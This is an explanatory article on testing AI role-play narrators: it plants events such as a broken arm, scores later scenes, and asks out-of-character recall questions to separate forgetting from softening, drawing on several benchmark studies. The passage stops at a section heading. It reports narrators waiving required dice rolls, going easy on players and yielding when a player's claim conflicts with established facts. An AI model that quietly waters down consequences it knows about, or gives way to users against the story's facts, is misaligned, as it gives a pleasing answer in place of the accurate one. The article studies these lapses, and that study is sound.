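# Telling forgetting from softening in AI role-play with out-of-character recall questions

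## Why an injury can disappear from an AI-narrated story

In AI role-play, a player and a large language model write an interactive story together. The player types what one character says and does, and the model narrates what happens next, including what the other characters say and how the world responds. People do this with general chatbots, dedicated storytelling services, and automated versions of the game master who runs a tabletop game such as Dungeons & Dragons. In these stories, events that should have lasting effects often stop having them. To find out why, a tester can check whether a later scene shows the effect, then step outside the story and ask the model directly what happened.

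In a hypothetical story, a character called Mara breaks her left forearm at turn 12. At turn 20 she breaks a promise to return a ferryman's boat. At turn 60 the narrator has her climb a rope with both hands, and the ferryman greets her warmly. The arm can't have healed unless the story has skipped ahead by a couple of months, and nothing in the text explains why the ferryman would have forgiven her.

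Both mistakes favor Mara, so the model may have gone easy on her, or it may have lost turns 12 and 20. A narrator without those turns would write much the same scene, because characters have two working arms by default and a ferryman with no known grievance has no reason to be rude.

### What the narrator has to work with

*Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (Ma, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the process formally. At turn $t$, the narrator takes the dialogue so far, $H_t$, and the player's new input, $u_t$, and writes a continuation, $y_t$, which is added to the history for the next turn. The continuation has to respond to what the player just did and move the story towards the next part of the plot. Nothing in this loop keeps a separate record that Mara's arm is broken. The model has to work out the state of the world again from the text each time it replies, which the paper gives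 as one reason why narrators contradict themselves.

A model's context window is the text it can read at one time when it writes its next reply. Windows have grown a lot, but according to *CriticaLLM* (2026), which presents an automated Dungeons & Dragons game master, the text of a tabletop adventure is often still too large for them. When a story outgrows the window, the oldest turns drop out. Many services therefore add a memory system, which stores summaries or excerpts of a long conversation and puts some of them back into the window. However, a summary can leave out the event that matters.

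So by turn 60 the fracture may still be in the context window word for word, may be reduced to half a line in a summary, or may be gone. From here on, forgetting means that the event is no longer available to the model, either because it left the text the model can read or because the model cannot recover it from that text. Unused memory means that the model can report the event when asked but does not bring it into the narration, for whatever reason.

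Softening is the narrower case in which the model has the information but leaves out, shrinks or undoes a harmful consequence more than it would an equally relevant harmless one. If a narrator drops Mara's fracture but would have dropped an equally relevant harmless fact just as readily, a general tendency to drop details explains the omission, and there is no need to assume softening.

Telling forgetting from softening takes an out-of-character question, one put to the model itself, outside the story. Asking the ferryman whether he remembers the boat isn't enough, because the model could reasonably write him as lying, or as hiding his anger until Mara steps aboard.

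### Evidence that narrators soften

Latitude, the company behind the text-adventure service AI Dungeon, reports on the release page for its model *Wayfarer-12B* that players repeatedly complained that modern models are "too nice" and never let them fail or die. The company blames reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training stage that rewards a model for replies people prefer, for steering models away from darkness, violence and conflict. In response, it trained Wayfarer on simulated adventures in which things go badly. One model narrated and another played, neither with access to the other's reasoning, and each adventure ran until the main character died or the text reached 8,000 tokens, roughly 6,000 words.

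This is a vendor's description of its own customers and product, and the page doesn't say how often any model spared anyone. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) likewise lists the public evidence on AI Dungeon as official feature documentation with no matched comparison. Still, a company with many players thought the complaint common enough to justify training a new model, which is some evidence that it is common.

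There is less measured evidence about narrators sparing the player. The closest 2026 result comes from *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which tested 22 models as referees for a horror game. The game's rules call for a dice roll when an action is uncertain and failure would matter. Each model received a short statement of the facts and a player's description of an action, then ruled on whether the player had to roll. On average, the models waived 9.26% of the required rolls and called for unnecessary ones 0.08% of the time. If a roll is waived, Mara makes the jump with no chance of falling. Lost text can't explain the waived rolls, because the facts were in the prompt.

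Part of the lopsidedness comes from the test's design, though. Three of the four phrasings nudged the referee towards success, and none argued for a roll. The average failure rate was 3.63% with plain phrasing and 17.05% with a bogus causal argument (the bricks have rough edges, so the climb is easy). Much of the effect Chen and colleagues measured therefore comes from the referee being easily persuaded, rather than reluctant to hurt players. We also can't infer much from a single ruling about whether an existing injury will last another 48 turns.

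Models also do worse when a role calls for harm. Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*, had models play 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels, while another model marked every lapse from the character's assigned traits. The score was

$$S = 5 - 0.5D - 0.1D_m + 0.15T$$

where $D$ is the sum of the deductions, $D_m$ the largest single deduction, and $T$ the number of turns the character spoke. Moral paragons averaged 3.21 and flawed but good characters 3.14. Egoists fell to 2.71 and villains to 2.62. Most of the damage comes at the step from flawed to selfish, and outright malice adds little. Among the villains' traits, the heaviest penalties fell on hypocrisy, deceit and selfishness.

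Yi and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which discourages those behaviours. That's plausible, but their results are less clear-cut than the headline finding. Among the ten most frequent traits, "loyal" drew the heaviest penalty at every moral level, and for villains it was penalised more than "cruel" (3.74 against 3.33). Some of the failures also didn't soften the story. Given a scene between two scheming rulers, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match with shoving and physical threats, which is a poor portrayal of the villains. The benchmark shows that models struggle with certain harmful characters, but leaves open whether the same models would let a broken arm heal overnight.

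The best-known finding on happy endings in AI-written stories is now dated. In *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?*, Tian, Huang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write film synopses from the same titles, genres and opening situations as human-written ones. Two plot shapes that end in decline made up 14.6% and 9.3% of the human synopses, but only 1.3% and 1.7% of GPT-4's. GPT-4's synopses did include setbacks, but they were quickly resolved. Tian and colleagues suggested RLHF as one possible explanation but did not test it.

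Later work compared models before and after that sort of training and found a different pattern. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had four successive training stages of one open model, OLMo 32B, continue the same published short stories. In continuations of stories from *The New Yorker*, conflict was the dominant emotion in about 47% of the raw model's sentences, against about 20% in the human originals. By the last stage it had fallen to 7.5%, while neutral narration had risen from about 13% to 45%. Sadness stayed fairly stable after the first stage of this further training. Training therefore muted the stories' emotions more than it made the stories cheerful. Consistent with this, *Spoiler Alert* (2026) found that leading models' stories had the lowest tension of any collection tested, measured by how hard a story's ending is to predict.

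Models also play characters cautiously. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) stopped 40 stories partway through and had six models play the characters from there. Of the 240 replays, seven ended with a goal achieved, while 39 of the 40 original stories resolved their central tension. The characters mostly waited and avoided irreversible moves, and the replays were no happier than the originals. When a character's profile called for crossing a line by force, threat, theft or deception, the action fell short 20% of the time, compared with 3% when the profile called only for pressing a point.

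Zhang and colleagues also interviewed the characters in separate copies of the conversation. One of them, Isolde Varne, said in every interview that she put her own supremacy before any moral restraint. But when the plot gave her a reason to use force, she backed off, as did the same model with her personality removed from the prompt. The paired test is meant to detect this kind of mismatch between a correct answer and behaviour. However, the interviews were in character and covered knowledge, relationships and personality, so they are not a direct precedent for asking about Mara's arm.

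AI narrators aren't always soft. *Co-Creativity at the Table* (2026) describes Alex, an AI that helps run Dungeons & Dragons games on the podcast *Adventure AI*. Alex handed out overpowered items, but the first season ended in an unwinnable fight and left the players complaining. Tone also differs between models. In *Analysing Historical Distortion in Large Language Model Roleplay*, Glasauer, Jahrmann and Brandstetter (2026) let visitors in a museum-style setting play through a 1936 murder case with a choice of five models. Two versions of GPT-4o produced slightly positive text on average, and the other three models produced negative text. A tester therefore has to measure whether a given narrator leans soft rather than assume it does.

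### Mistakes that do nobody any favours

Narrators also make mistakes when there is nothing to soften. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) built ConStory-Bench, a set of 2,000 prompts for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words, and used an automated checker to find contradictions. In one example, a hospital file names a patient as Michael Johnson and an identity card later names the same patient as Robert Wilson, a change that benefits no one in the story. Most of the errors involve factual details and timelines.

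The rates vary widely. GPT-5 with reasoning made 0.113 errors per 10,000 words, or about one in every 88,000. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 0.520, and the worst system, LongAlign-13B, made 3.664. The true figures are probably higher, because the checker found only 550 of 1,000 errors that the researchers had planted to test it. Two professional web novelists found 171, so checking by eye is not a good alternative. Errors accumulate as the text gets longer, and for most types the gap between the original fact and the contradiction is a quarter to a third of the story's length.

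A story of 10,000 words fits easily into a modern context window, so the name Michael Johnson was still available to the model when it wrote Robert Wilson instead. A narrator can therefore contradict a fact that is still in its context and that it has no reason to avoid. Li, Guo and colleagues found that in two Qwen models, entropy, a measure of how widely probability is spread over possible next words, was 12% and 19% higher in the faulty passages than in the text as a whole. They infer that the model does not err unknowingly, which seems too strong. Higher entropy means that several continuations had a real chance of being chosen. It does not establish that the model could have stated the right answer, and the researchers did not ask it to.

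Ma and colleagues include a simulated player, which ConStory-Bench lacks. A second model plays a role in one of 100 film plots, while a third checks each of the narrator's replies and stops the run at the first confirmed conflict. After 20 turns, the best narrator, GPT-5.2, still had no conflicts in 42% of the stories. Contradictions of established facts occurred in 40% to 68% of runs, depending on the model. In a typical case, a character is standing on a bridge and then in a doorway without having moved.

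That player was deliberately difficult, but factual conflicts were almost as common with a cooperative one. With GPT-4o-mini as narrator, cooperative runs lasted about twice as long, 46 turns instead of 22, and 56% of them had a factual conflict, down from 60%. The narrator has to remember Mara's fracture for 48 turns, which is longer than the average run in any condition that Ma and colleagues report. Stronger models have come out since, and their rates may well be lower. Still, a motive isn't needed to explain why an injury disappears over that many turns.

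### Reading the two measurements together

The paired test starts with a planted event, which the tester deliberately puts into the story at a known time and with a known lasting effect. Mara's fracture and her broken promise are both examples. For the narrative check, the tester scores whether the narration reflects the event in a later scene where it should matter, such as the rope or the meeting at the river. For the recall question, the tester asks the model about the event directly, out of character. The two results place each event in one of four cells.

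| | Narration shows the consequence | Narration does not show it |
|---|---|---|
| **Model recalls the event** | Memory and narration both work | Softening |
| **Model does not recall the event** | Lucky guess, or a faulty measurement | Forgetting |

If the model correctly reports Mara's fracture when asked out of character but still has her climb the rope with both hands, a reasonable first guess is that it had the information and didn't use it. If its answer shows no record of her being hurt, a reasonable first guess is that the missing information is enough to explain the climb.

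The test is weakest in the cell for events that the model recalls but does not show. The tester has observed only that the model did not use what it recalled, and softening is just one possible cause. The hospital patient with two names could fall in the same cell if the model gave the right name when asked. No published study appears to have run this exact design on the consequences of events in role-play. The closest evidence comes from 2026 studies that pair recall questions with behavioural tests in assistants and companion characters. In these studies, the gap between recall and use can be large even for harmless facts.

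A detail can be "shown but not recalled" for several ordinary reasons. The narrator may have mentioned a sling at turn 57 and continued from that after forgetting turn 12, so Mara climbs one-handed although the model can't recall how she got hurt. The ferryman may be cold because surly ferrymen are a stock figure, and the tester then mistakes his manner for a remembered grudge. Or the recall question may have failed because it was poorly worded or the model refused to leave the story. Ideally, this cell is nearly empty. If many results fall in it, one of the two measurements is unreliable, and the diagnoses in the other cells become doubtful too.

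Forgetting and softening are worth telling apart because they need different fixes. Forgetting calls for a longer context window, a better memory system, or a standing note that Mara's left forearm is broken. Softening calls for different instructions or different training, such as Wayfarer's training on failed adventures. The wrong fix can seem to work for a while. If turn 12 is missing from its window, a narrator trained to be brutal can break Mara's other arm at turn 61 and satisfy everyone who found it too nice, but the first fracture will still be missing from the story.

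Fixes for memory problems also need checking. Ma and colleagues compared HiAgent, a memory system built on GPT-4o-mini, with the plain model. With HiAgent, violations of plot commitments, such as the required order of events, fell from 26% of runs to 4%. Factual conflicts barely changed, going from 60% to 59%, though the runs also lasted longer, which gave conflicts more time to occur. The share of runs in which the narrator ignored what the player had just done rose from 13% to 38%. They suggest that the system compressed the player's concrete actions into vaguer summaries. If the summary of turn 12 records only that Mara had a difficult climb, it leaves out the injury that should keep her off the rope.

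## Planting events and scoring the scenes that should show them

Planted events and the scenes that test them are harder to write than they look. If either is too loosely specified, a narrator can leave out Mara's injury without making a mistake, which makes the score meaningless.

### Building a test item

"Mara hurts herself in a fall" is too vague to test, because a narrator could give her a day of bruises and stay consistent with it. "Mara breaks her left forearm and can't grip or bear weight with that hand for eight weeks" specifies the injury, its effects, and how long they last. The consequence of the broken promise should be just as specific, since people react to broken promises in many ways. For example, the ferryman might send word that Mara can't cross in any of his boats until she pays for the one she kept, which a later scene can show.

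The event also has to be true in the story. If the player types that Mara breaks her arm, the narrator may treat it as a suggestion and have her land on her feet. The safest method is for the tester to write turn 12 by hand and insert it into the transcript as the narrator's reply, so that every run contains the same words, though this makes the test somewhat less realistic. The alternative is to let the model narrate the fall and keep only the runs in which the bone breaks, but this excludes the runs in which the model avoided the injury at turn 12.

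Next, the tester logs the event in a record of story facts. An entry for the fracture could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Fact | Mara's left forearm is broken |
| Planted | Turn 12, day 3 of the story |
| Effect | She can't grip or bear weight with her left hand |
| Ends | Day 59, or earlier if the story gives a cause |
| Who knows | Mara and her travelling companions |

The last two fields follow *We Are What We Remember* (Jia, Wu and colleagues, 2026), whose MemReal-Bench tests long conversations with fictional characters. Its records include when a state stops being valid and which characters could have known about it. Without these fields, a tester could mark a narrator down for letting a character use an arm that has healed, or count it as an omission when a stranger doesn't ask about the fracture.

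The turns that follow should continue the same story without involving the arm, mentioning other injuries or offering a cure. Scripting them guarantees this. If the model narrates them live, it may undo the injury early, say by having a travelling healer mend the bone at turn 30. The tester should keep such runs and report them separately as early undoings, because discarding them would remove the runs in which the narrator was softest.

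The scene comes at turn 60, when the player types something like "I take hold of the rope and try to climb to the ledge", without mentioning the arm. The word "try" matters because "I climb to the ledge" announces a result, and a narrator that accepts it may be deferring to the player rather than sparing Mara. Ma and colleagues suggest that models tend to give way when a player's claim conflicts with established facts.

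### Two checks before using an item

Before any full-length run, the tester checks that the event and the scene together produce the consequence, and that the scene alone does not. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) filters its test items for AI assistants in the same way.

To check that the fall and the rope are enough, the tester gives a capable model only those two events, with everything between turn 12 and turn 60 removed. The arm should stop Mara or at least change how she gets up. If it doesn't, the scene probably doesn't call for the effect, and its omission after 48 turns wouldn't be evidence of either forgetting or softening.

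A different model or a few human writers should do this check. A narrator that softens Mara's scenes will soften them here too, and the tester would then discard the items that expose the softening. If the other model or the writers pass an item and the narrator under test fails it, that failure is worth reporting separately, because the narrator is unlikely to have forgotten a fracture from one turn earlier.

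For the other check, the model sees the rope scene without the fall and should not invent a bad left arm. The rope scene works well if the effect is specific, because any narrator might make a climber's arms burn, but few would give her one useless hand. The ferryman scene is riskier because he may be surly anyway. Scoring only his demand for payment for a particular boat mostly fixes this. The tester should also repeat the check. Even if none of 20 runs shows the effect, the true rate could be as high as about 14% (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

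*Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) builds a similar comparison into every score. It tests whether assistants act on what users have told them, for example by allowing for a pollen allergy when planning a picnic. The judge saw two replies to each request, one from the system with memory and one from the same model without it. The system passed only if its reply took what the user had said into account in a way that the other did not. A tester can do the same with the rope by comparing the narrator's reply with one from a copy that was never shown Mara's fall.

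### When the right answer is silence

A narrator that mentioned every past injury in every scene would score very well on the items described so far. Each item therefore needs a resolved version, in which the arm has healed or the ferryman has forgiven the debt before the scene begins. Adding one turn is enough, such as one where a healer cuts off the splint on day 60 and Mara's grip has returned, and everything else stays the same. The narrator can then correctly leave the arm out or mention that the old break aches in the cold, but having Mara fail the climb because her arm is broken is an error.

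Results from assistants suggest that this control matters. In *TriggerBench*, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting gave the necessary reminder in 98% of the plain cases, but responded correctly in only 44% of cases where the conversation had already removed the risk. Giving reminders is a different task from narration, and the second figure covers fewer kinds of task, but a high score on active events doesn't establish that a model is keeping track of them.

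Sometimes the narrator resolves the event by skipping ahead in time. If it writes "three months later" at turn 50, the arm has healed, and the narrator is right not to mention the injury at turn 60. For this reason, the tester logs time in story days rather than turns. If the player asked for the skip, the item is void. If the narrator skipped ahead unprompted just as the injury was about to matter, it has still avoided the consequence, and the tester should count these cases separately and compare them with skips in harmless versions of the story.

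Genre causes a similar problem. Action heroes shake off wounds, and in Dungeons & Dragons a long rest restores all of a character's hit points. A narrator that follows such a convention isn't softening the story. The tester can rule out this explanation by stating in the opening instructions that injuries heal at normal speed and that there is no healing magic. That statement is also a hint that injuries matter, so it will probably raise the scores and has to be worded identically in every version.

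A scene is worth scoring only if the planted event affects what can happen in it. If Mara is listening at a door, a good author may not mention her injured arm, since mentioning it in every scene would be tiresome. To check whether a scene is a fair test, the tester can show two or three readers the fall and then a version of the scene that ignores it. If they don't object, the scene isn't a fair test. The tester might also allow three replies before scoring the injury as absent, because a narrator may get Mara up to the ledge in one reply and have her collapse in pain in the next.

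### A scale for the narration

"Did the narration show it?" has more than two answers. The five levels below separate the common ones, with an invented passage for each.

| Level | Sample passage at the rope | Reason for the score |
|---|---|---|
| Shown with effect | Mara gets one knee off the ground, but her left hand won't close on the rope. After the third try she shouts for someone to haul her up. | The injury changes what she can do |
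| Mentioned only | Mara glances at her splint. A few minutes later she is standing on the ledge, looking out over the river. | The injury is in the text, but nothing follows from it |
| Minimised | The arm twinges as she climbs, no worse than a bruise by now, and she reaches the top without slowing. | The text shrinks an eight-week injury to a twinge |
| Absent | The rope holds. A few minutes later Mara is standing on the ledge, looking out over the river. | No trace of the injury, and no description of how she got up |
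| Contradicted | Mara goes up hand over hand, then hangs from her left hand while she feels for the ledge with her right. | The action requires a sound left arm |

The levels aren't ranked from good to bad. A contradiction is a worse continuity error than an absence, but on its own it isn't stronger evidence of softening, because a narrator that had lost turn 12 would readily write one. Minimising is more informative. A narrator can't play down an injury it has no trace of, so a twinge in the arm suggests that some information about turn 12 was still available, though perhaps only a vague summary.

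Some passages fall between levels, and the tester should decide how to classify these before scoring begins. If the narration says that Mara's arm healed overnight, it contradicts the log, but it fits better under "minimised" because it acknowledges the fracture before undoing it, for the same reason as the twinge. A complaint about a broken promise, such as the ferryman's "You never brought my boat back", is a mention and arguably also a consequence. The tester can check the passage against the effect recorded in the log beforehand. If the ferryman complains but then ferries her across for free, the refusal recorded in the log hasn't happened, and the passage counts as mentioned only.

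The effect can also appear without any mention of its cause. Jia and colleagues count a reply as using a memory if the character acts on it, for instance by keeping a distance the user once asked for, even if nobody refers to the earlier conversation. They don't count a reply that merely echoes the user's latest message or offers general sympathy. By the same standard, a narrator shows the effect if it has Mara tie the rope around her waist and call for help because one hand is useless, even if it never mentions the word "fracture".

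The simplest way to get a single rate is to count only scenes scored "shown with effect" as shown. Reporting the other four levels too lets readers choose a different cutoff.

### Auditing every reply

Staged scenes catch only the lapses that the tester planned for. NCP-Bench, the film-plot benchmark of Ma and colleagues, compares every reply with everything the story has established so far. Each film begins with a fact ledger of 8 to 31 short statements, including negative ones (Tony Stark has no electromagnet in his chest yet). It also has about 12 commitments, which are rules about what must stay true, what must happen first and what the player must achieve. After each reply, a model acting as auditor works through four steps:

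1. It checks the reply for conflicts with the ledger, the commitments and what the player just tried to do. If it finds one, a second pass judges the case again with a higher bar for evidence, and a confirmed conflict ends the run.
2. It adds new lasting facts to the ledger and marks outdated ones as negated, keeping them on file. When unsure, it changes nothing, and it doesn't accept a character's word as fact.
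3. It decides whether the current step of the plot has happened.
4. It records which commitments the story has now met.

Because a conflict ends the run, the share of runs with a factual conflict understates the differences between models. GPT-5.2 lasted 32.9 turns on average, and 40% of its runs contained a factual conflict. Kimi-K2.5 lasted 2.9 turns on average, and 66% of its runs contained one. That works out to roughly 1.2 factual conflicts per 100 turns for GPT-5.2 and 23 for Kimi-K2.5. Of the 600 runs across six models, only 3.5% reached the 100-turn limit without a conflict. The task isn't impossible, since a human author narrating *Iron Man* handled all 19 of the player's moves and reached every plot step, although that is one person and one film.

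These results come from a stress test in which the simulated player is told to make whatever move is most likely to expose an inconsistency while staying inside the story. It accuses suspects without evidence, rushes ahead and misuses objects. When GPT-4o-mini narrated for a cooperative player instead, 19 of 100 runs reached the limit, up from 3, and violations of commitments fell from 26% to 9%, but factual conflicts hardly fell.

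NCP-Bench also gives the narrator the current facts at every turn, so facts dropping out of the context window can't explain most of these conflicts. The prompt includes a warning not to let the player's wording "erase consequences", but it also makes advancing the plot the highest priority of each turn. That gives the narrator a reason, unrelated to kindness or memory, to override a fact. In the *Indiana Jones and the Temple of Doom* story, the ledger listed a raft as fully inflated, but the narrator later described it as deflated and had someone try to pump it up. If anything, that error made things harder for the characters.

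An audit of this kind can't replace the staged scene, because the factual check looks only for contradictions. A narrator that never mentions Mara's arm again, and never describes her using it, would pass at every turn. The ledger still helps with the paired test, since it catches a narrator healing the arm at turn 30. It also shows how often the narrator contradicts facts in general, which gives a baseline for judging a missing fracture.

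The auditor seems fairly reliable when it reports a conflict. Human experts reviewed 100 final results for GPT-4o-mini and disputed four, all borderline cases of a fact changing. This review mostly checks for false alarms, and finding conflicts the auditor missed would require reading the runs from the start. The measured rates also depend on which model is the auditor. With GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.2 as auditors, GPT-4o-mini's rate of factual conflicts was 60%, 64% and 67%, and its rate of commitment conflicts was 26%, 32% and 41%.

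### How well judges agree

In the paired test, a judge (a person or a model) has to score both the recall answer and the narration. Scoring recall is easier, because an answer either says that Mara broke her left forearm or it doesn't. The usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of items on which two judges agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each says yes. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

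| Study and judges | Recall answers | Use in ordinary replies |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues: GPT-5 and the majority of three people | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Jia and colleagues: a model and the majority of ten people | 0.86 | 0.60 |

Feng and colleagues also compared GPT-5 with a second model, Claude Opus 4.6. They report kappas of 0.91 for recall and 0.88 for behaviour in their main text, but 0.87 and 0.81 in their appendix. Agreement is higher on recall in both cases. The gap is wider for Jia and colleagues, whose character dialogue is closer to role-play, though they checked only 30 recall answers and 60 ordinary replies. Their human annotators also agreed more on recall (0.85) than on use (0.61), as measured by Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two judges. This suggests that much of the disagreement comes from the question rather than from any weakness of the model judge.

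In *MemUse*, Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara (2026) had two annotators judge whether an AI diary companion's replies demonstrated memory of a topic that the user had brought up again. One said yes 72.2% of the time and the other 22.5%, with a kappa of 0.19. The same two people reached 0.70 when judging whether a specific fact was present. The paper labels these fact judgements "Direct QA", but they seem to cover facts in ordinary replies rather than answers to recall questions. The annotators found the fact in only 9% to 14% of cases, whereas the companion answered at least 45% of such questions correctly when asked directly. The 0.70 therefore can't be used as a figure for recall, but it is good evidence that narrow questions produce better agreement than broad ones.

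Training the annotators also helped. After Sumida and colleagues took two new people through three worked examples, the pair's kappa on 56 replies was 0.57. The model judge, GPT-5.4-nano, and one of these annotators each marked 51.8% of the replies yes, yet the kappa between them was only 0.21. A judge can get the overall rate right while mislabelling many individual items. Many such errors would make the paired test unreliable, because it matches each event's narration score with the recall answer for the same event. On another set of replies, Sumida and colleagues found a success rate of 25.4% with a stricter model as judge and 76.1% with a more lenient one.

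For the rope scene, the judge should therefore answer four narrower questions instead of choosing a level directly. Does the text mention the injury? Does the injury hinder Mara or change what she does? Does the text make the injury milder than it is in the log, or undo it? Does she do anything that needs an uninjured left hand? A fixed rule then turns the answers into a level. The judge also shouldn't know how the model answered the recall question, since that could sway a close call. Knowing which system wrote each reply may matter less. When Feng and colleagues hid this from their judge and shuffled the order on 200 samples, 95% of the verdicts stayed the same.

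### Correcting a use rate for judge error

The use rate is the share of recalled events that the narration also shows. If the model recalls 100 planted events and its narration shows 50 of them, the use rate is 0.50. An imperfect judge will usually report a different rate.

Two figures describe the judge's errors. Sensitivity, $Se$, is the share of passages that really show the consequence which the judge marks as shown. Specificity, $Sp$, is the share of passages that really don't show it which the judge marks as not shown. With a true rate $p$, the expected observed rate is

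$$p_{obs} = Se \cdot p + (1 - Sp)(1 - p)$$

Suppose sensitivity is 0.85, specificity is 0.95 and the true use rate is 0.50. The judge correctly counts $0.85 \times 0.50 = 0.425$ and wrongly adds $0.05 \times 0.50 = 0.025$, so the observed rate is 0.45. Solving for $p$ gives the correction, which epidemiologists also use for imperfect medical tests:

$$p = \frac{p_{obs} + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

Here that is $(0.45 + 0.95 - 1) / (0.85 + 0.95 - 1) = 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.50$.

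The direction of the error depends on the true rate. With this judge, a true rate of 0.90 is measured as 0.77, and a true rate of 0.10 as 0.13. Differences shrink by a factor of $Se + Sp - 1$, so a real gap of 20 points between two narrators appears as 16. If the observed rate is below 0.05, the formula gives a negative number, which is best read as a true rate close to zero.

To estimate sensitivity and specificity, people label a sample of the passages, ideally resolving disagreements by discussion, and the tester compares the judge's labels with theirs. Estimates from a small sample are imprecise. If 40 of the labelled passages really show the consequence and the judge identifies 34 of them, sensitivity is 0.85, with a 95% range of about 0.74 to 0.96. Across that range, the corrected value of an observed rate of 0.45 falls from 0.58 to 0.44, and chance variation in the use rate itself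 adds further uncertainty.

Errors in scoring recall also distort the use rate, because they put the wrong events in its denominator, but the effect is usually smaller. Suppose the model recalls 80 of 100 events and the narration shows 40 of those 80, for a use rate of 0.50. If the judge wrongly credits the model with recalling one more event, and the narration doesn't show it, the rate falls to 0.49.

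The judge's errors matter more when their rates differ between harmful and harmless events. Harmful consequences may be harder to spot, since a narrator can convey an injury through a slight hesitation or a change of grip. Suppose the judge's sensitivity is 0.75 for harmful events and 0.85 for the matched harmless ones, with a specificity of 0.95 for both. A narrator that shows half of each will then appear to show 40% of the harmful events and 45% of the harmless ones. This five-point gap would look like softening, even though the narrator treated both kinds of event alike. The tester therefore has to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately for harmful and harmless events, and correct each observed rate with the matching estimates.

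## Asking the recall question out of character

Calculating the use rate requires a count of the events the model recalls, and that count depends on how the tester asks. An easy question inflates the count, and a question asked at the wrong moment changes the scene the tester wants to score.

### Branching before the scene

If the tester asks about Mara's arm at turn 59 and then continues the story, the question and its answer are the most recent text the model reads before the rope scene. The scene no longer tests whether the narrator would have brought up the fracture unprompted.

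*SimpleToM* (2024) suggests how large this effect can be. Each of its 1,147 two-sentence stories contains a fact that one character doesn't know. In one, a venomous snake is hidden in the toolbox that Emily carries past her neighbour. GPT-4o correctly judged whether the character knew the fact in 95.6% of the stories, but correctly predicted what the character would do next in only 49.5%. When the researchers put the first question and the model's answer back into the prompt, its accuracy on the prediction rose to 82.8%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 67.0% to 96.9%. In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026), a similar reminder raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 28.9% to 63.2%. These results come from two-option questions put to older models, so the numbers won't carry over to narration, but a recall question in the main conversation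 is the same kind of reminder.

Asking after the narrator's reply is no better, because the reply can influence the answer. If the narrator had Mara climb with both hands, the model may infer that she has no injuries. If the narrator mentioned her splint, the model can take the answer from that reply.

The solution is to save the conversation at turn 59 and continue from separate copies:

```
Turns 1–59 (fracture at turn 12, broken promise at turn 20)
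 ├─ Branch 1: the player tries to climb the rope    → score the narration
 ├─ Branch 2: "List Mara's current injuries"        → score the answer
 ├─ Branch 3: "What happened to Mara at the bridge?" → score the answer
 └─ Branch 4: a question about an invented event    → score the answer
```

Only the first branch can go on as the story. Feng and colleagues likewise ran their recall and behaviour tests in separate sessions.

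Each question gets its own branch, because "did Mara break her arm?" gives away the answer to "list Mara's current injuries". Long runs of questions also cause errors. In *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025) gave GPT-4.1 a list of 980 made-up pairings of objects and places, then asked 1,960 yes/no questions about them in one continuous context. The model accepted 12.7% of the false pairings in the first 280 questions and 64.9% in the last 280, while it still recognised nearly all the true ones. A dozen questions about Mara would do far less damage, but separate branches take little extra effort.

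The copy has to include the memory system's stored notes as well as the transcript. If all the branches write to the same store, the recall question can carry over into the rope scene. Testers who branch by editing and resending a message in a chat app should check for this, since the app may keep notes on the message they replaced.

### From open questions to multiple choice

Suppose Mara fell from a bridge at turn 12. The tester can ask about the fall in at least four ways, which the table lists from least to most helpful.

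| Question | What it gives away | What a correct answer establishes |
|---|---|---|
| "List Mara's current injuries." | The topic | The model can find the fracture with little help and treats it as unhealed |
| "What happened to Mara at the bridge?" | The place, and that something happened there | The model can recover the event once a cue points to it |
| "Did Mara break her arm?" | The event itself | Very little, unless the model also rejects invented events |
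| "Which did Mara break: her left forearm, her right forearm, her left ankle, or nothing?" | The event and a short list of details | The model can pick the right detail, or guessed it (a one-in-four chance) |

The open question comes closest to testing the recall the narrator needs at the rope, where the player's message mentions neither the bridge nor the arm. However, a model can fail it without having forgotten anything, by listing only the injuries it rates as serious or by treating the arm as healed. If it answers "none now, though she broke her forearm on day 3", it recalls the event but is wrong about how long the effect lasts. The tester should score recall of the event separately from the judgment of how long its effect lasts.

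How much people seem to remember can depend heavily on whether they are asked an open or a closed question. In *Large-scale study of human memory for meaningful narratives*, Georgiou, Can and colleagues (2023) had participants read a story and then either retell it or say which of a set of statements had appeared in it. Scrambling the story made the retellings much poorer but barely affected recognition. Participants also recognised most of the details that hardly anyone included when retelling.

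Language models also do better when they see the options, though they don't remember the way people do. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six chatbots on the same questions with and without five possible answers. They scored higher with the options, partly because they could rule some out, and the paper treats its multiple-choice scores as upper bounds. The chatbots ranked in much the same order either way, so a tester who only needs to compare two narrators' recall can probably use either format. The use rate, however, depends on the absolute score.

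Suppose the narration shows 45 of 100 planted events, and the model can report all 45 however the tester asks. If it recalls 60 events in response to open questions, its use rate is 45/60, or 0.75. If it recalls 90 in response to yes/no questions, its use rate is 45/90, or 0.50. The easier yes/no questions make the same narrator look much more prone to leaving out what it knows.

The tester should therefore choose one form as the main measure before seeing any results. The open question seems the best choice, because if the model reports an event only when the question names it, the model may not have been able to recall that event in the rope scene. The tester can then use the forms that give more hints to follow up failures. If the model misses the fracture on the open question but describes the fall when asked about the bridge, it can still recall the event when given a cue.

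For multiple-choice questions, it helps to copy *LifeBench* (2026), a memory benchmark that pairs each open question with a version offering four answers plus "not in memory". Without that last option, a model that has forgotten the event can only guess.

### Wording the question

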